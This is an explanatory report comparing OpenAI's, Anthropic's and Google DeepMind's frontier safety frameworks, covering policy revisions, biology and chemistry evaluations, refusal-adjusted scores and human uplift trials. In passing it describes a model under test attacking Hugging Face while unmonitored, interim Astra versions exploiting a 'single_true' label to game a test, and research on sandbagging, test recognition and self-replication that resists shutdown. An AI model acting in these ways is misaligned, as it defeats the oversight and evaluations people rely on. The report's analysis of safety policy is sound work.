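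OpenAI's central promise is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It lists evidence that could support such a judgement, including how often expert testers get past the safeguards and how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards). It commits to choosing a target for each safeguard but publishes no minimum in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objects that OpenAI gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is largely right about the High level, because an outsider could catch OpenAI releasing a High model with no safeguards but would struggle to show that existing safeguards were insufficient.

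The rule for Critical models appears much stricter, since OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not written that standard, but said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because the old text no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, attributes the company's new precautions to the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model.

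The break-in exposed a gap in version 2, which tied misuse safeguards for High models to external release and misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use. The model that attacked Hugging Face had reached neither stage because OpenAI was still testing it. Safeguards that apply only when a company expects danger give little protection against unexpected capabilities. Constantin reports, for example, that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

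### Which risks OpenAI tracks, and why persuasion is no longer one

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
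- **Net new:** the same attacker could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Dangers that don't meet OpenAI's criteria can become Research Categories, which the company studies without setting thresholds. In 2025 these included sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list. It argued that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully without access to classified information.

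The second criterion can leave a danger without a threshold because the tests for it are poor, even if the harm would be enormous. OpenAI responds that research will make such dangers measurable and that it can then set thresholds for them. This is reasonable as long as the research advances faster than the models.

OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion in the 2023 draft but removed the category in version 2. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it could deal with the rest through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It also said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which of the five it failed.

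In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to respond to much of the problem but denied that this excuses OpenAI. He pointed to the old Critical threshold for persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Ordinary persuasion, such as better advertising or political messages, probably does fail the test of severity. The old Critical level is much harder to dismiss, because a model that persuasive could work on thousands of people at once, talking bank staff into moving money or engineers into handing over passwords. OpenAI kept a small part of this concern in another Research Category, long-range autonomy, which includes a model's ability to trick people as part of a cyberattack.

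### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required stronger filters and better protection against theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, intending to specify them as models improved.

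Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of revisions to its framework. Before issuing version 2.0 in October 2024, the company reviewed its first year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the safety buffer it had promised. The new version extended the interval between full tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical buffer. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet calculate a buffer with confidence. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.

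Anthropic also extended its framework, adding a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. But some relaxations were conveniently timed. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by an employee. That argument fits the threat, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

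Through all these revisions, Anthropic kept one central promise, which version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states at the start as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

### The change of February 2026

Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk low. It says it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

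For known biological weapons, Anthropic's plans nearly match its recommendations, because it intends to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects them to meet the recommended standard. The two diverge as the danger grows. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections of about the same strength to more kinds of request, but it recommends protections strong enough that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get past its safeguards. That would probably take security at about SL4, the second highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For automated research, it recommends that a developer be able to show that no state-backed team and no insider, including the developer's chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is to run security research projects, keep comprehensive logs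 of its AI development, test the model's alignment and publish an account of the results.

Many of these plans come from a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to report on them and to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had finished on 6 October 2026. The method covers only the filters against biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic itself judged that it had succeeded.

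### Risk Reports and when outsiders must review them

The other main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers all the company's public models together, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those already covered. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must also disclose where its practice departed from the previous report.

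Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a structured argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument has eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists the ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

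The same report corrected the February report, which had not considered the platforms where contractors rate the answers of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had discovered that its filters against biological weapons were off on these platforms, which affected 133 million conversations. It therefore raised its estimate of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of the same kind exist.

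This is good evidence that the reports disclose information a company could have kept to itself. Mowshowitz had doubted that they would be useful, but changed his mind for this reason in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The same case is also evidence that a careful argument can rest on an incomplete list of dangers, in this case one drawn up by Anthropic's own staff.

A reviewer from outside might have caught the omission, but Anthropic has to commission a full external review only when two conditions both hold:

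1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
2. The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with the conclusions.

A model that could replace the world's leading weapons specialists would not meet the first condition unless it could also automate AI research. A fully published report on a highly capable model would not require a review either, no matter how poor its reasoning. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to ask for a review at any time, though the result may stay private.

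When a full review takes place, its terms are fairly strong. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see everything the law allows Anthropic to share, and they can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. But a critical review could arrive after the decision it concerns. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers after the chief executive has approved it and within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for their comments within thirty days.

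### How Anthropic defines automated research

The definition of the automated research threshold matters more than any other in the policy because the first condition depends on it. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, so that further acceleration seems likely.

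Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when that increase happens in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the effort may produce less than twice the progress.

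Anthropic has had trouble settling on this definition. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed the same because other sources of progress were drying up. It excluded this case because it thought the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. On that reading, a company could depend on AI for most of its research and still be below the threshold.

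The current threshold is also higher than an earlier one. From March 2025 the policy had a separate threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says in it that adding earlier thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible.

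### The missing threshold for cyberattacks

None of the four rows in Anthropic's table concerns hacking, the field in which OpenAI gave its first Critical rating. Anthropic's high bar for catastrophe may explain this, since an attack on hospitals or banks could be ruinous without threatening human existence. Anthropic does restrict its models' hacking abilities, as it did with Claude Opus 5, and its Risk Reports can include threats beyond the four. But without a threshold, outsiders have no stated level of ability against which to check those restrictions. Hacking ability alone also cannot make a model "highly capable" in the sense that leads to external review.

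Cybersecurity is the only category in OpenAI's policy where a High rating requires safeguards against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use, whereas Anthropic has a separate threshold for misalignment.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, but it had not confirmed the danger either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had been slow to act on safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, security meant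 to withstand the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

These reasons reflect a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

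Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 and had pushed for the change for about a year, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone if necessary, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

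Mowshowitz and other critics regard the change as a broken promise, and the history gives them a good argument. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it would probably find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. So when it made the commitment, it had already foreseen the obstacle it cited in 2026. Version 3 exempts Anthropic from stopping in the situation where a promise to stop is most valuable, when stopping would hurt the company and competitors carry on.

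Anthropic's three reasons also differ in strength. The impossibility of SL5 is a sound reason not to promise it. Ambiguous results are a weaker reason, because Anthropic had a workable response, which was to apply the safeguards when in doubt. Anthropic says the trouble with ambiguous results was that they did little to persuade other companies and governments, but it could still keep its own commitments without persuading them. The argument from competition assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which any developer can believe about itself.

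*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a position between the two sides. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It welcomes the Roadmap and the Risk Reports but notes that both still depend largely on self-reporting. GovAI's main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It thinks that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how the other companies react.

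The two sides also disagree about whether firm promises change what a company does. Anthropic's experience suggests that they can. Anthropic says the ASL-3 requirement pushed it to develop better filters, which it needed before it could release its models. That requirement was specific and achievable, unlike the undefined levels above it, which suggests that a company can usefully make binding commitments for the next level even if it can't do so for every future danger. The Roadmap is meant to create similar pressure, but Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model if it misses one of the Roadmap's goals.

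Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 of its policy that it could still stop, even though it had given up the promise to do so. In November 2026 it activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). By the end of that month it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

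### How each company may respond to its rivals

Both frameworks let a company take its competitors into account. OpenAI's requirements apply by default, but the company may loosen them if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic has no general duty to delay, but it takes one on if it is far ahead or if its rivals behave well.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | May proceed; must explain its reasoning if it relies on marginal risk | May loosen its own safeguards, but must keep them stricter than the rival's |
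| All rivals with highly capable models can show that the risk is contained | Must match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can | Usual requirements apply |
| No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Usual requirements apply |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | No specific commitment |

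To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay stricter than the rival, which limits a race to the bottom. If two companies followed this rule, the laxer one could not use the other's conduct as a reason to loosen its safeguards further. The clause offers less protection against a company with no such rule, which could keep lowering the standard for everyone else.

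Anthropic has extra internal requirements when it relies on an argument about marginal risk. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

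Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research, and both are narrow. The first applies only while Anthropic is in the lead, and delaying uses up that lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead, it would have to wait at most about six months before a rival caught up and the promise lapsed. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models have the danger under control, so a single careless rival would void it. Neither would apply in a close race between several companies if only some of them were careful.

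If every company adopted Anthropic's second promise, it would be equally consistent with all of them being careful, each bound by the others' good conduct, and with none being careful, each waiting for proof about the rest. The promise could sustain a safe arrangement once one existed, but it gives no company a reason to be the first to take care. Anthropic's preferred solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

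## Question sets compared with expert scores: biology and chemistry

OpenAI and Anthropic both set a threshold at the point where a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Neither can test for that directly, because the experiment would be unethical. The cheapest substitute is a set of questions about problems that arise in real laboratory work. Specialists write the questions, other specialists answer them, and the developer gives the same questions to each new model. Writing the questions is expensive, but reusing them requires no laboratory or volunteers.

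The specialists' answers provide the expert baseline needed to interpret a model's score. A score of 45%, for example, is high on questions where trained virologists average 22%. The developer uses the baseline to pick an indicative threshold, often the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. A model that knows less than a specialist would be a poor substitute for one, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a score below expert level as a natural point for ruling out danger.

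### Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting

To judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the High level, OpenAI started from the hypothesis that a novice's main obstacles include laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and seldom write down. It ran four question sets:

- The virology set, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one.
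- ProtocolQA Open-Ended takes well-known published procedures, inserts a serious error into each, describes the failed result and asks for the correction.
- The tacit knowledge set consists of multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field.
- TroubleshootingBench resembles ProtocolQA, but its authors wrote it from procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online.

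| Test | Questions | Who set the baseline | Threshold | Astra's raw score | Refused questions left out | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% |
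| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% |

OpenAI's 80% threshold for tacit knowledge is the share of questions on which the most common expert answer was right, not the 80th percentile of expert scores. Pooling answers this way usually cancels out individual mistakes, so this threshold is probably stricter than one good expert's score. The other three thresholds do use the 80th percentile or something close to it, but they come from small groups. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and a different 12 could easily have changed it.

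### How refusals change a score

OpenAI trains its models to refuse many dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates a refusal-adjusted score, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. This score is an upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had answered every question.

Counting refusals as successes changes one of the four verdicts. On the tacit knowledge set, Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60, below the threshold of 48. The adjustment adds 16, for a total of 54.

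Astra probably didn't know the answer to all 16 refused questions. SecureBio uses a less generous method that leaves out refused questions. If none of the refusals earned credit in the raw score, Astra got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, or 86.4%, which is still above the threshold. (The table gives the same calculation for the other sets, where it changes no verdict.) To reach 80% on the full set, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right, while random guessing among four choices would have given it about four. The verdict therefore probably holds, unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

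The upper limit makes sense for a safety decision but is a poor measure of progress. Astra refused notably more questions on some of these sets than earlier models did, which raised its adjusted scores. OpenAI attributes the largest jumps mostly to its safety training rather than to greater knowledge of biology. It would be better to test a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. OpenAI did this for the Critical level but reported adjusted scores for the High level.

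### Why OpenAI treats Astra as High

Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as successes. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, and added that laboratory studies with human participants might change this conclusion. It had reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, applying the High safeguards while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

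The four results justify applying the "cannot rule out" rule here, but they don't prove much more. Oddly, Astra fell short on the well-known published procedures but passed the test on unpublished ones, where knowledge of the literature should help least. Either the two sets measure different skills or a baseline of 12 or 19 people is too imprecise for the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on any single test for this decision, but says it is still unclear which combination of evidence would be enough.

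None of the four sets is about chemistry. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers the potential harm from biological threats greater than from chemical ones, and it uses these tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Its High rating therefore covers chemical weapons without a separate chemistry score.

OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three sets that Astra passed, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, because models may have saturated them. A test is saturated when models do about as well as the questions allow, so their scores no longer show which model is better. This can happen well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers. If every new model passes the same sets, the results can no longer change OpenAI's decision.

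### What the scores can measure

Question sets are good at showing what a model knows and, if the format stays the same, whether its successor knows more. The format matters. OpenAI once used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model had to pick a single right answer, and its o1 and o3 models both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio later tested them on the version that requires every true statement, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, according to Reed and colleagues. The stricter version is also harder to pass by guessing. With four statements, a random guess has a one-in-four chance of picking the single right answer, but only about a one-in-sixteen chance of picking exactly the right combination.

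SecureBio also tested a pre-release version of Astra, and OpenAI published the results. The model set a record of 57.8% on the virology test. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two other SecureBio question sets, scoring 65.9% against 66.5% on one and 61.6% against 67.6% on the other. It improved much more on a practical task, rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. A helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

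A high score still does not show that a person using the model would succeed in a laboratory. In ProtocolQA, for example, the model receives a description of the procedure someone followed and what went wrong. A novice would have to notice the failure, work out which details mattered, describe them and carry out the correction by hand. Controlled trials with human participants test those steps, so OpenAI treats their results as a possible reason to revise its rating.

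### Testing for the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns novel threats, so questions about existing procedures are of little use. The company instead gives the model some of the results from real experiments and asks it to predict the rest. Three of the four current tests are new and use unpublished data, which a model cannot have memorised during training. None of the four involves designing a pathogen, but OpenAI regards them all as proxies for the ability to design something dangerous.

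| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus used to deliver genes assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | — |
| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Results of a screen of three bat viruses against 35 mammalian proteins | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
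| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear over 30 days in viruses that infect bacteria, and in their hosts' plasmids (lower is better) | 9.40 | — | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The four scores use different scales. The AAV score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the variants in the right order and 0 if its order is no better than chance. The SHP2 score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average every time. The coronavirus score is a composite. The co-evolution score is the same kind of measure as log-perplexity, applied to mutations instead of words. If it is an average in natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at the threshold would assign about 24 times as much probability as the helpful-only version of Astra did to the mutations that occurred.

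Astra crossed none of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. Astra scored little better than GPT-5.6 Sol, except on SHP2. Its failure to reach the thresholds is fairly good evidence that its ability is limited, because the tasks are easier than the work they stand in for. On SHP2, for instance, the model sees about half the measurements before it predicts the rest, and someone designing something new would not have that advantage.

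It is much less clear that the thresholds are in the right place. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says they were difficult to set. For the three new tests it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the co-evolution test it also used a statistical prediction based on other runs of the experiment. For AAV it took advice from experts inside and outside the company. The experts judged what score would be worrying, but OpenAI reports no scores for people on these tests, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.60 on SHP2 is routine for a specialist or higher than any person could score.

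Anthropic has used a test from the company that developed OpenAI's AAV test, but this one has a human baseline. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology have taken it, according to *Dyno Therapeutics*, an online summary of that company's work with Anthropic. They had to build a model from a small set of measurements, use it to predict how other sequences would function and then design better ones. The baseline lets Anthropic compare its AI model with scarce specialists, as its threshold for novel weapons requires. This comparison doesn't show how much harm a model at their level could do.

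OpenAI has retired two older Critical tests because they were flawed. One asked the model to find which of five similar proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that only one answer was right, but some interim versions of Astra inferred it from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". A model that knew this could get 20% of the tasks right by guessing, against a threshold of 30%. The final Astra scored 0%, down from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

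In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences and competed against Ledidi, a free design program. OpenAI had set the threshold at winning 90% of the time, and Astra won 11.27%. The test's weakness was that an AI judge predicted how well each sequence would work, and no laboratory checked the predictions. OpenAI expected that, as models improved, it would become harder to tell real progress in biology from skill at reproducing the judge's mistakes.

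Even the replacements cover only part of the Critical threshold. OpenAI lists creative ideation among the obstacles to a novel threat, and the threshold also applies to a model that completes the engineering of a biological threat unaided. Three exploratory tests published with GPT-6.2 in November begin to address both. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another gives separate grades for the novelty and accuracy of computational methods the model invents. In the third, from Sequitur Research, the model carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms.

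### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic judge biological ability

Google DeepMind measures its models against Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The biology level, as recorded by the Frontier Model Forum in May 2025, applies to a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

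Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Readers could therefore see that the model had improved, but couldn't tell whether the improvement mattered. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favours Gemini because it answered the easier version. Version 3.1 of the company's framework, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds at which the company must assess and reduce a risk before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as one of the update's two main changes.

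OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports also had gaps. Reed and colleagues checked all three companies' spring 2025 reports against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts. None of the companies included a sample question or said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Without a sample question, an outsider can't tell whether a high score reflects recall of facts or an ability to plan.

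Anthropic already treats its leading models as having crossed CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, so scores on questions about those weapons now have little effect on its judgments. Whether the models have crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, is still an open question. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict with a more specific reason. The model still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts.

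Anthropic looks for such weaknesses partly by having teams of specialists work with the model on an open-ended problem and asking other experts to grade their reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Questions with one right answer each would not reveal that kind of error. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to say what higher number would have changed its verdict, and was not convinced that the method would detect a sudden advance before it happened.

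## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous work

The thresholds for known weapons concern what a person could do with a model's help. An uplift trial comes closer to testing this than a question set, which measures what the model knows. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with a model or with ordinary resources (usually the internet), give both groups the same task and compare the results. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than they would have done without it. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than those who don't. With enough participants, random assignment spreads such differences about evenly between the groups, so researchers can attribute the remaining gap in results to the model.

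### How to read an uplift ratio

The uplift ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 2 means people with the model succeeded twice as often, and a ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Because a trial covers only a sample of people, researchers also give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true ratio in about 95 of 100 such trials.

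Suppose that two groups of 75 people attempt a difficult task and five people in each group succeed. The ratio is 1. A standard approximation for the interval starts from the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of the ratio's natural logarithm:

standard error = √(1/5 − 1/75 + 1/5 − 1/75) ≈ 0.61

95% interval = e^(−1.96 × 0.61) to e^(1.96 × 0.61) ≈ 0.3 to 3.3

A company could truthfully report "no significant uplift" and still not know whether its model was dangerous, because that result is compatible both with a model that makes no difference and with one that triples the success rate.

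This interval is wide because few people succeeded. If 38 of the 75 people in each group had succeeded, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.4. Trial designers therefore have to trade precision against relevance, because most novices will fail a task hard enough to resemble the real threat.

### Planning trials, 2024 to 2026

The early trials tested plans, which are easy to collect and safe to grade. In a study published in January 2024, the research organisation RAND gave teams up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Expert graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Some teams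 also struggled with refusals, so the result reflected the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the experts' larger gain is weak evidence that a model may help people more if they already know the subject.

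Anthropic's 2025 trial found a much larger difference. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte staff graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the internet group's 25%.

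That ratio compares marks, not successful attacks. It could overstate the practical benefit, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain an error that would make it fail. It could also understate the benefit if the extra marks came from the steps where most people fail.

Anthropic ran two more uplift trials on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders in the virology trial gave scores and also counted critical failures. The control group's mean score was 0.27 out of 1. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the results, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Counting failures separately is an improvement because it shows that the newer model brought people closer to a workable protocol but still left them with several serious errors.

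Amazon ran the largest planning trial, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people, most of them with a little relevant education but no expertise. Specialists graded their plans without knowing who had used the model. For each threat, one group planned with the internet, another with a model that had not yet been released, and a third with the internet before revising the plan with the model the next day. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

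Only the radiological plans met this standard. In chemistry, the trial found no material uplift, even though graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the plans people made with it. The standard is strict, however, and Gupta and colleagues also corrected for the number of comparisons they made, which guards against false positives but makes smaller real effects easier to miss. Their test of revised plans, by contrast, may overstate the model's effect. No group spent a second day revising with the internet alone, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time.

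### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 used tasks with checkable results instead of plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with or without language models. Those with models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

This figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a person who gets 5% of answers right has odds of 5 to 95. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times its original level. That is a large effect, and the whole interval for the odds ratio lies well above 1.

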